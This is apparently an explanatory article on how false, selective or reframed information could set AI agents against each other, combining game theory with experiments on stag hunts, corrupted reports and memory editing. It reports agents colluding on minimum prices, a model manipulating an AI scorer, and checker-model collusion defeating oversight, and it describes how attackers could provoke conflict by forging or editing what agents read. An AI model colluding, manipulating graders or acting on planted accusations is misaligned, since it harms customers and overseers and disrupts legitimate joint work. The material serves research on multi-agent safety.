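# Whether AI Systems Could Be Induced to Treat One Another as Adversaries

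## What it means for AI agents to treat one another as adversaries

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes several steps toward a goal, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages or placing orders. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents. If three agents share a machine, one might find that work it finished an hour ago has been undone. Another agent may have made a mistake, followed different instructions about the same files, or deliberately tried to stop it, and the agent has to choose its next step before it knows which.

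A wrong guess about another agent's intentions can start a fight that none of the agents' owners wanted. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, including one such clash over a shared codebase in which agents with incompatible instructions mistook one another for saboteurs. Researchers explored whether false, partial or badly framed information could produce this kind of opposition more generally in a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026, which drew on much older work in game theory.

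### Opposition as conduct

An agent treats another as an adversary when it expects harm from that agent and therefore acts to block, exploit, punish or pre-empt it. This definition describes conduct and does not imply anger or fear. "Expects" and "believes" are shorthand for predictions about the other agent's behavior, as inferred from an agent's actions and written reasoning.

Researchers can apply a definition of this type to experiment logs. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a study of simulated groups, used a language model to judge from descriptions whether each action between members of two groups was hostile, meaning aggressive, harmful or hateful. Some of the experiments also used a five-point scale that runs from friendly behaviour through avoidance to threats and violence. The word "hateful" brings a feeling into the definition, but the examples attached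 to it (attacks, threats, harassment, discrimination) are all observable.

The "because" in the definition is harder to establish. An agent may shut down another's program because it expects sabotage or because the program has frozen. The agent's written reasoning helps, though a model's account of its own reasons is not always accurate. An experiment gives better evidence if it changes only what the agent learns about the other agent and checks whether its behavior changes.

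Agents can come to oppose each other because their goals conflict. If two companies' purchasing agents bid for the last free warehouse, one must lose, and better information will not help. Agents may also come into conflict when each can gain by defecting, even though both would be better off if both held back, as with a shared fishing ground. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark named GovSim, in which 15 language models managed a simulated fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Even the most advanced of those models, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

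The remaining possibility is that the agents' beliefs about each other change while their goals and payoffs stay the same. This is the central case for induced conflict. Information manipulation means changing what agents believe about each other through false, selective or reframed information. Correcting those beliefs should remove the reason to fight, which it would not do in a clash of goals. But the correction has to come before the misinformed agent retaliates, because after that the other agent has true grounds for treating it as a threat.

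### What one agent knows of another

A language-model agent consists of a model and the software around it, called scaffolding. The model takes in and produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The prompt is the text that sets the agent's task. The context is everything the model can take in at one step, including the prompt, recent messages and the output of its tools. Memory is a store of earlier notes that the scaffolding can bring back into the context. A message channel, such as a shared forum, carries text from one agent to another.

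An agent judges other agents mostly by text, such as messages, log entries and lines in its own memory, while people judge a colleague partly by face, voice and years of acquaintance. Anthropic observes that only context, scaffolding and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another, which means that anyone who can write into an agent's context can change how it sees the agents around it.

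The text an agent receives from another agent may be wrong. In one of the company's experiments, a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take, and relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the researchers raised this rate, the company's Mythos 5 model stayed near 85% accuracy, while its Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

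Agents may also fail to share relevant information. The same researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents held pointed to the wrong option, and only facts held by individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes and groups of other models in 17% to 36%, although a single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents were not in conflict with each other. Groups chose wrongly because members did not share what they alone knew, or did not press it against an apparent consensus.

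Framing is subtler, since every word can be true. "User 2 restarted the server" and "User 2 killed your process" may describe the same event, but an agent that reads the second has more reason to prepare a defence. The amount of accurate history an agent recalls can also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) presents evidence that longer recall erodes cooperative intent in language-model agents. In one test, three agents played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared benefit. The experimenters replaced short-memory agents with agents that recalled a history forty times as long. A short-memory agent kept trying to sustain cooperation even when both other agents had long memories.

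Some of this text stays in an agent's memory, where a false line can affect every later exchange instead of just one. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot alter the model itself but can edit the agent's profile and memory, which hold its long-term beliefs about its partners. The attacker could be the platform's operator, a compromised piece of software in between, or an outside contractor trusted to configure the agent. The paper adds that an agent could corrupt its own beliefs by storing a mistaken conclusion and later building on it, which the paper calls an extreme case but one that can't be ruled out in open-ended systems.

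### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and a large group of colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give the broadest taxonomy of such failures. They sort them by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, the group trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Although neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle, the specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialised models.

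Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since it covers an overfished lake as well as wars and lawsuits. Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want. It is typically secret and harms outsiders. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse.

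This scheme has no separate category for changed beliefs and instead covers them under what the group calls risk factors, mechanisms that can lead to more than one type of failure. The most relevant is information asymmetry, where one party knows something that affects a joint decision and the other does not. A seller who knows that a used car is sound still cannot get a good price for it if the buyer has no reason to believe the seller. Two agents can likewise miss a profitable deal because each is unsure what the other would accept. More capable agents will not necessarily overcome this problem, because the obstacle is their incentive to conceal information.

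Commitment is a possible remedy. An agent commits to a course of action by making it impossible, or against its own interests, to back out, and the commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through. Credible commitment is harder for software agents because their owners can deploy them remotely and create or delete them at will. Commitment also carries a risk, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

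Multi-agent security, another of the risk factors, covers attacks that arise when many agents interact. Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment in this area that comes close to isolating the effect of a model's belief about the other party. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when its instructions said that another language model would do the scoring, and never when they said that a human would. Only the description of the scorer differed. The result is modest because the model was small and is now old, had learned the trick in training, and was exploiting a weakness in a scorer that posed no threat to it.

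### Two games, and what talk can do in them

Game theory explains why a change of belief is sometimes enough to end cooperation and sometimes makes no difference. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), an address by a philosopher who studies how social conventions evolve. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

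| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma with two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has a full set of oars, both are very tired, and camping on the near shore is tolerable, each prefers not to row whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

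In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a manipulator cannot change an agent's best choice by changing its beliefs about the other player, because defection gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on those beliefs. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag brings 4*p* on average and hunting hare brings 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4. An agent that estimates *p* at 0.8 will hunt stag. If a rumour lowers its estimate to 0.7, it will hunt hare instead, even though neither the game nor the partner's intentions have changed.

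When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, a player's best choice can also depend on what it expects the other to do. Skyrms assumes a 0.6 probability that another round follows each one, and compares two strategies. One always defects, and the other, "trigger", cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on. Two trigger players have an expected total payoff of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each. If a trigger player meets a constant defector, the trigger player gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4, while the defector's expected total is 7. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, which gives the repeated game the structure of a stag hunt. With these numbers, trigger has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the other player also uses it is above 2/3.

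In a stag hunt, hunting hare out of distrust is not in itself adversarial, because it harms the partner only by withholding cooperation. A distrustful agent becomes an adversary when it also acts against its partner, for instance by locking the partner out of a machine before the partner can do damage.

These models describe players who calculate, and language-model agents may behave differently. The agents may also all deviate in the same way at once. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, ruining their joint reward even though they could communicate.

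Most of what one agent writes to another is what economists call cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be verified. He showed that cheap talk can bring partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, explains that there is always an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, because if nobody believes them, nobody has a reason to make them meaningful. Messages can inform only if the interests of sender and receiver overlap to some degree.

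Game theorists disagree about how much a promise in a stag hunt reveals about what a player will do, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out the two positions. Robert Aumann considered a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better if the other player hunts stag, perhaps because this leaves more hares. He conjectured that an agreement to hunt stag in this game conveys nothing, because a player who intends to hunt hare has the same motive to promise stag as one who intends to keep the promise. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would bring about the better outcome anyway. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), they reject both the view that communication generally leads to efficient results and the view that it is never credible. Laboratory evidence gives them some support. In the experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000), play without communication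 converged on the worse equilibrium, and non-binding talk beforehand moved it toward the better one.

Agents can still be manipulated even though cheap talk is weak, because an accusation is as easy to make as a promise. In the stag hunt above, a reassuring message has to keep *p* above 3/4, while an accusation only has to bring it slightly below that.

### When suspicion is welcome

Cooperation between agents can also be a failure, as it is in a cartel. Each seller in a price-fixing arrangement could gain today by undercutting the others, but holds back because it expects them to hold back too, and to retaliate if it doesn't. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with the customers left out of the payoff table. Agents readily enter such arrangements. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell in a simulated market with a private channel between them, they had agreed on minimum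 prices by the third round. The mutual distrust that would split a useful team would also split these sellers, and proposals to reward informers rely on this.

Cooperation among agents can be unwelcome outside pricing too. Hammond and colleagues point out that several of the more promising methods for keeping advanced AI safe depend on AI systems not working together. Some have one model check the output of another, and others train a model against an opponent that searches for its faults. A check is of little use if the checker and the model it checks learn to cooperate.

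Making agents more or less suspicious in general would therefore help in some places and do harm in others. The same difficulty arises within a single team. In the experiment with the lying scout, the listener needed to doubt one source, while in the one with the scattered facts, the groups needed to take a lone dissenter seriously. Anthropic's researchers note that human trust is conditional for this reason. Courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and in markets people with bad reputations lose business. Agents do not yet have equivalent arrangements, and they usually meet without a reputation to lose or a partner that remembers them.

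## How a message can turn willing cooperators into opponents

A stag hunt is easier to disrupt when more than two agents must all join. Suppose four agents can each hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and an agent that hunts stag gets nothing if any of the others hunts hare. A four-member software team faces much the same choice when a joint release works only if everyone finishes their part, but each member could complete a smaller job alone.

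### How much trust a group needs

Let *q* be the chance that all three of the other agents hunt stag. Hunting stag brings 10*q* on average and hunting hare brings 3, so stag is the better choice only when *q* is above 0.3. If the others choose independently and each hunts stag with probability *p*, then *q* = *p*³, so *p* has to exceed the cube root of 0.3, about 0.67.

If each of the four agents thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hunt stag, hunting stag has an expected value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. If a rumour that the group is unreliable lowers that estimate to 60%, the expected value falls to 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16. This is less than a hare is worth, so all four hunt hare, even though they would all still rather share the stag. Each agent then sees the other three abandon the stag hunt, which makes the rumour look true.

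The same rumour would not change what two agents do. Stag would fall in value from 9 to 6, still twice the value of a hare. The trust that an agent needs in each of its partners rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Number of hunters | Trust needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares how several theories choose between the two outcomes. One theory, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, assumes that each player starts with a rough guess about what the others will do. If a hare is worth 3 and a stag is worth 10, the guess is that each of the others hunts stag with probability 0.7. When everyone must join to catch the stag, hunting it is worth an average of 3.43 to each of four hunters, slightly more than a hare, but only 2.40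 to each of five. As the group grows, a smaller safe payoff is therefore enough to make players choose the hare.

A larger group can also help cooperation if only some of its members need to take part. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) uses the example of an online platform for practising a foreign language. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and nothing otherwise. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. Once the expected number of people is above about 6.4, an undecided person does better to join even if no other undecided person will, because at least one of the people who always join is likely to be there.

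The four-player calculation also assumes that the rumour affects trust in every member and that the members choose independently. If the rumour concerns only one agent and trust in the other two stays at 0.9, trust in the accused has to fall below 0.37 before hunting stag is no longer the better choice. Copies of one model may also choose alike. If the other three always make the same choice, trust of 0.6 means a 0.6 chance that all three hunt stag, and hunting stag is still worth 6 on average. The next section describes research in which language models played a four-player game of this kind.

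### Acting on a rumour without believing it

An agent may know that a rumour is false and still abandon the stag hunt because of it. Suppose it thinks that each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of believing the rumour and hunting hare. Its expected payoff from hunting stag is then 10 × (2/3)³ = 2.96, slightly less than the payoff from hunting hare. The others may reason the same way, so all four can know that the rumour is false and still hunt hare, provided that none of them is confident that the others know.

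Beliefs about other people's beliefs are called higher-order beliefs. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much can depend on the difference between common knowledge and something very close to it. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only the first player learns which one they are in. In the usual game, the safe action is best for both. In the rarer game, both gain if they take a risky action together, but a player who takes it alone loses more than they would have gained together. When the rarer game comes up, the first player's computer emails the second's, which automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

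If the second player receives nothing, the usual game is more likely, so that player chooses the safe action. If the first player knows that the rarer game has come up but gets no confirmation, either the first email or the reply was lost. The first email is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply can be lost only if the email arrived. The second player is therefore more likely than not to play safe, so the first should too. The same argument applies to a second player who confirmed and heard nothing back, and then to every longer exchange, so the players never take the risky action, however many emails get through.

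*Faulty Communication*, a later study of the same game, found that the result also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Agents could be in this position if they share overlapping channels but no channel that all of them read.

Small errors about payoffs can have a similar effect to lost emails, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved for games with two players and two actions in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Suppose two hunters each get 10 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The value of a hare varies, and each hunter sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value. A hunter whose estimate is above 10 hunts hare whatever the other does. If the estimate is just under 10, the other hunter's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the other will hunt hare. Hunting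 stag is then worth only about 5, so hare is still the better choice. Repeating the argument shows that both hunt hare whenever their estimates are above 5. A matching argument that starts where a hare is worth less than nothing shows that both hunt stag when their estimates are below 5.

The hunters therefore give up the stag even when a hare is worth 6 and each of them knows that value almost exactly. Game theorists call the surviving choice risk-dominant. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as roughly the best reply for a player who has no idea what the other will do and treats every probability as equally likely. Stag is risk-dominant in the two-player game with payoffs of 10 and 3, but hare is risk-dominant in the stag hunt that Skyrms used, where the payoffs are 4 and 3.

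These results describe players who correctly follow long chains of reasoning, and people are often less cautious. In a stag hunt experiment by Spiller and Bolle, the outcome with the higher joint payoff predicted choices better than risk dominance did. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and actions, but found that the outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors.

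### From withdrawal to attack

Distrust is more dangerous when each side can attack the other instead of just withdrawing. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a homeowner who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither man wants a gunfight, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) uses this example to explain strategic complements, where aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other.

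Actions are strategic substitutes when aggression by one side makes aggression less attractive to the other. For example, suppose two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each wants to cross first, but a driver who is convinced the other won't brake does better to brake. Game theorists call this the game of chicken.

When actions are strategic complements, purely defensive steps can start a fight because they look like threats and provoke counter-steps. This is the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis traced an early statement of it to Rousseau, who held that everyone would be better off at peace, but that a person with no guarantee of avoiding war is anxious to begin it at a moment of his own choosing, before a neighbour does. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) cites the summer of 1914 as an example. Germany's war plan required it to defeat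 France before Russia could fully mobilise, so Russian mobilisation triggered a German attack on France, even though Russia had given assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany.

An agent that locks shared files to protect its own work could alarm another agent in the same way, since the second agent sees only that it has lost access. A later section covers research in which language models played security-dilemma games.

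### A provocateur with nothing but words

A third party can provoke this kind of fear on purpose. In September 2000, Ariel Sharon, then leader of the Israeli opposition, helped spark the Second Intifada by visiting the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses this episode to introduce a model in which an extremist can only send a message.

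The leaders of two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action at the same time. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | B is dovish | B is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| A is dovish | 0 | −*d* |
| A is hawkish | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

Here *d* is the harm of being dovish when the other side attacks, *μ* is the gain from attacking a dovish opponent, and *c* is A's cost of aggression. Each leader knows its own cost but not the other's. If A thinks B will be hawkish with probability *p*, A gains *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* by being hawkish instead of dovish. This gain rises with *p* when *d* is larger than *μ*, which makes the actions strategic complements, and falls with *p* when *d* is smaller, which makes them substitutes.

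As an example of the spiral of fear, suppose *μ* is 2, *d* is 6, and each leader's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The 20% of leaders with costs below 2 are hawkish whatever they expect, and the 40% with costs above 6 are always dovish. The remaining 40% would be hawkish or dovish to match their opponent.

A leader in this middle group is better off being hawkish if its cost is below 2 + 4*p*. Since at least 20% of opponents are hawkish, every leader with a cost below 2.8 should be hawkish. But then at least 28% of opponents are hawkish, which raises the cutoff to 3.12. Each further increase is smaller, and the cutoff settles at 3.33. So a third of leaders are hawkish, although only a fifth would attack an opponent they knew to be peaceful. The committed doves keep the cutoff from rising further. If every leader's cost were below 6, there would be no committed doves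 and every leader would attack.

The model also includes an extremist who sympathises with A's side and benefits from aggression by A, but prefers B to stay dovish. Everyone knows these preferences. The extremist also knows A's cost, but not B's, and sends a public cheap-talk message before the two leaders act.

The message carries information even though it comes from a known troublemaker, because the extremist has a reason to keep quiet in most cases. Provoking B is bad for the extremist unless it also turns A from dovish to hawkish. If A's cost is very low, A will attack anyway, and if it is high, A will stay dovish even after a provocation. With the numbers above, the extremist sends the provocative message only when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens in about one case in ten.

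B infers from the provocation that A is about to turn hawkish, so B attacks unless it is a committed dove, which means it attacks with 60% probability. A learns nothing new from the message, since it already knows its own cost, but it attacks because B has heard the message and will probably act on it. Each side is right to fear the other, but only because both respond to the message.

The extremist also does harm by staying silent. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. The silence rules out leaders in the middle range, who would have been dovish without an extremist, so a larger share of those who remain are hawks. As a result, B and A both become slightly more hawkish. In the example, the chance that both sides are dovish falls from 44% without an extremist to 36% with one. Every type of leader on both sides is worse off, including hawkish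 leaders of A who share the extremist's taste for aggression.

In this equilibrium the extremist causes a fight without lying, by releasing accurate information selectively. B correctly infers from the message what A will do.

### Why the two sides may fail to ignore it

The model also has an equilibrium in which both leaders ignore the messages and act as if there were no extremist, so it shows only that provocation can work. But a leader who expects the other to react to a message cannot safely ignore it.

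An agreement to stay calm after a provocation is hard to reach. A call for calm reveals as little as the promise to hunt stag that Aumann considered, because a leader who plans to attack would make it too. A leader who proposes calm may also be suspected of being a hawk trying to catch the other side off guard, or may lose support by appearing weak. Baliga and Sjöström find that a large enough reward for responding aggressively eliminates the equilibrium in which both sides ignore the extremist.

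Talk between the two leaders can have the opposite effect to talk by the extremist. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a case with no committed doves, in which every leader attacks if nobody can communicate. They then let each leader say "Hawk" or "Dove" before acting. Fairly tough leaders say "Hawk", because in this equilibrium it lets them predict exactly what the other will do. Fear would otherwise have spread through these leaders. Once their messages set them apart, peaceable leaders who exchange "Dove" messages can trust each other, as long as very tough leaders who also say "Dove" are rare. If the gain from aggression is small enough, the probability of peace is close to one. The article leaves open how far two leaders could defeat a provocateur by exchanging messages with each other.

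### When a provocation cannot work

The provocateur loses this power when actions are strategic substitutes. Any message that makes B more hawkish then makes A more dovish, as a driver brakes on seeing that the other driver will not. The provocateur wants A to be more hawkish and B more dovish, so it always sends whatever message keeps B calmest. That message is the same whatever A's cost is, so it carries no information and nobody responds to it.

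A pacifist, who above all wants A to be dovish, can influence the conflict when actions are substitutes. A peace rally in A's country signals that A will back down, so B becomes more hawkish and A does back down. B gains and A loses. When actions are complements, the pacifist has no influence, because it would always send the calming message. Kellogg Insight quotes Baliga as saying that dovish extremist action "cannot work", but in the model this is true only for complements.

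The two sides may not know which kind of game they are in. If there is a small chance that B will back down when provoked, the provocateur's strategy still works and is even more tempting. If the chance is large, A no longer expects a hawkish reply, and the provocation fails.

People did not follow this theory closely in a laboratory experiment reported in *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017). An interested third party with private information sent a public message to two players in conflict. The third parties did not use their information strategically, but hawkish messages still made the players more likely to be hawkish, and dovish messages made them less likely. The third party's own incentives made little difference to how players responded. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that a message works as a focal point, an option each player expects the other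 to choose because it stands out. If so, a provocateur can succeed without being well informed, and players can follow its message without working out the provocateur's motives.

### Software agents in place of leaders

The players in Baliga and Sjöström's theory reason about each other's reasoning, which language-model agents may do only partly or inconsistently. That would weaken the theory's chain of inference, but the agents might still be provoked. The human experiment found an effect without strategic communication, and an agent that takes messages at face value could be easier to provoke than one that considers why they were sent. Only experiments can show whether agents respond more like the players in the theory or the people in the laboratory.

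A shared forum or log closely resembles the public channel. In the model, a private message to A would be useless because A reacts only to what B has heard. However, agents may not all have the same messages in context, so one agent often cannot be sure what another has read. Unlike the extremist, an attacker who can edit agents' memories can also give each agent a different false account of the other.

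The assumption that motives are known is less secure. An agent may be unable to tell whether a message came from its partner, its partner's owner or an outsider. Baliga and Sjöström observe that provocateurs gain power when others cannot distinguish their actions from those of a country's leaders. They cite the American naval patrols that were sent into the Tonkin Gulf in 1965 to provoke an attack and that the North Vietnamese probably could not distinguish from official policy. A forged message could easily create the same confusion among software agents.

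However, an outsider will often know less than the model's extremist does about the agent it hopes to influence. An uninformed provocateur risks its worst outcome, in which B turns hawkish while A stays dovish. This outcome is most likely when tension is low, so a group that is already suspicious is a better target.

Agents also differ from political leaders in ways that could make them harder to provoke. A leader who appears weak may lose an election, but an agent has no similar reason to avoid appearing weak unless its developer has rewarded it for standing firm. A developer who configures every agent in a system can also instruct them all to ignore unverified accusations and tell each one that the others have the same instruction. Rival governments have no common authority that could do this, and neither do agents that belong to different companies. But agents following this instruction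 would also ignore true accusations that haven't been verified.

Developers can change the payoffs too. An agent that trusts a hostile partner loses less if it keeps backups. In the numerical example, cutting the harm *d* from 6 to 3 lowers the share of hawkish players from 33% to 22% before anyone sends a message. If the harm falls below the gain from aggression, which is 2, the actions become strategic substitutes and the provocateur's messages no longer have any effect in the model.

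## Broken promises, corrupted reports and false gossip

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports 720 trials in which language models from six families played the four-hunter game from the previous section. As before, each agent scored 10 if all four hunted the stag, and 3 for hunting a hare. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word, read the words it was allowed to see, wrote out its reasoning and chose stag or hare. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own score. The words were not binding, but earlier work had found that adding them raised cooperation among language models in this game from zero to 96.7%.

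### One traitor among four hunters

The researchers then replaced one of the four agents with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. They call it a Byzantine agent, after a computer science problem in which a group must coordinate even though some members are faulty or deceitful. The table shows how often the other three agents hunted stag.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
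|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traitor | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One traitor | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two traitors | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One traitor that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

All four agents must join to catch the stag, so no group with a constant traitor ever caught it. El Mir and colleagues write that about half of the honest agents kept cooperating after detecting the betrayal, but that average includes the first round, when nobody had yet betrayed anyone. Over the last four rounds, the average is 38%.

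Hunting hare is the best reply to a partner that will never hunt stag, so the agents that need explaining are those that kept hunting stag and got nothing. Whether an agent did this depended mostly on its model. Once betrayed, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the trial in 13 of 13 trials and DeepSeek in 19 of 19, but Llama did so in only 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned an average of 2.42 points a round, while Llama and Qwen earned 0.45.

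In its written reasoning during one trial, Mixtral identified the agent that had promised to hunt stag but hunted hare, predicted that it would do the same again, and hunted hare itself. In another trial, Qwen had lost four rounds in a row to the same traitor. It noted that one agent had hunted hare every time, but reasoned that the repeated friendly words "might indicate a growing trust" and hunted stag again.

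El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of model, with the dividing line at giving up in half of trials. The description fits some models well. In a further set of trials with groups of two to six, Mixtral gave up in all 68 of its trials and Qwen in none of 70. But Qwen gave up in 7 of 15 trials when it played alongside GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o changed type with group size, giving up in all 27 of its trials in groups of four but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. How a model treats a traitor may therefore depend on the group it is in. All of the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from 2024, so the particular types are weak evidence about current systems.

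GPT-4o also hunted hare in the first round, before any betrayal, in 8 of 13 trials with one line-up and 4 of 14 with another. In one case all the other agents had broadcast some form of "stag", and GPT-4o wrote that the differences in capitalisation might be a sign of uncertainty.

With a traitor that hunted hare only half the time, the group caught the stag in 12% of rounds. The traitor averaged 2.64 points a round, against 2.37 for the agents it deceived. El Mir and colleagues present this difference as an 11% premium for deception, but the margin of error on each figure is more than 0.7 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the traitor gained by deceiving the others.

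None of these agents could attack the traitor. They also could not punish it by withdrawing when it hunted hare, because it then received 3 points whatever they did. The experiment measures how quickly agents stop relying on a partner that breaks its promises, but it does not show whether they would have retaliated if the game had allowed it.

### Telling agents that some messages are hidden

Cooperation also collapsed in groups with no traitor. In these trials the researchers limited which words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every word and the other three saw only the central agent's. The researchers mentioned these limits in the instructions to some groups but not others. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

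| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told what they could see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The agents in the two ring conditions saw the same number of words, so missing information alone cannot explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that an agent told about hidden messages wonders what the unseen players intend, while one that isn't told takes the visible messages at face value. In this game an agent needs to be about two-thirds confident in each of the others, so modest doubt about an unseen player can make hare the better choice.

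But the instructions also differed in other ways. Agents that were told about the limits also read the prompt "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?", which hints at danger. The instructions for the other groups left out the number of players, so an agent in the ring that saw two other words had no reason to suspect that a fourth hunter existed. The researchers also hid that hunter's past moves from the agent.

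Leaving out the number of players seems to have had a separate effect. Groups that saw every word succeeded in 77% of rounds when they knew there were four players, and in all rounds when they did not know the number. All the agents in the top row of the table knew the number, so comparing results within that row avoids this problem. Success there still fell from 70% to 5% when the instructions described a ring. The disclosure probably accounts for much of the collapse, but the leading question may have strengthened it.

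The models split the same way here. In the ring, with the limits disclosed, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. Agents that were unaware of the ring still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when the researchers changed the line-up of models.

In the star, honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time when the traitor was at the centre and 28% when it was at the edge. El Mir and colleagues conclude that deception and restricted visibility compound each other. But honest agents in a star with no traitor hunted stag only 24% of the time, so a traitor at the edge made things no worse than the disclosure already had.

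This suggests that someone could set agents against each other without lying. Telling every member of a team that it cannot see some of its colleagues' messages may be enough to make them stop relying on one another, even if it is true. El Mir and colleagues warn developers that they can cause this by accident when they describe a system's structure to the agents inside it. Concealing the structure also has a drawback. The trials with undisclosed limits contained no traitor, and an agent that does not know about a hidden colleague cannot work out that the colleague is letting it down.

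### Honest agents made to look like defectors

An honest agent can also look like a traitor if someone alters its report before the others read it. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this with stag hunts in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. They used seven models, and each group consisted of two, three or five copies of one model. The agents took turns stating their choice, their confidence and a one-sentence reason. For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed the choice and had the same model write a new reason to match. Later speakers saw only the altered version.

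The main results come from groups of five that needed at least three agents to hunt stag to succeed. Groups succeeded in 97% of rounds when the simulator altered one agent's reports, but in only 12% when it altered four agents' reports.

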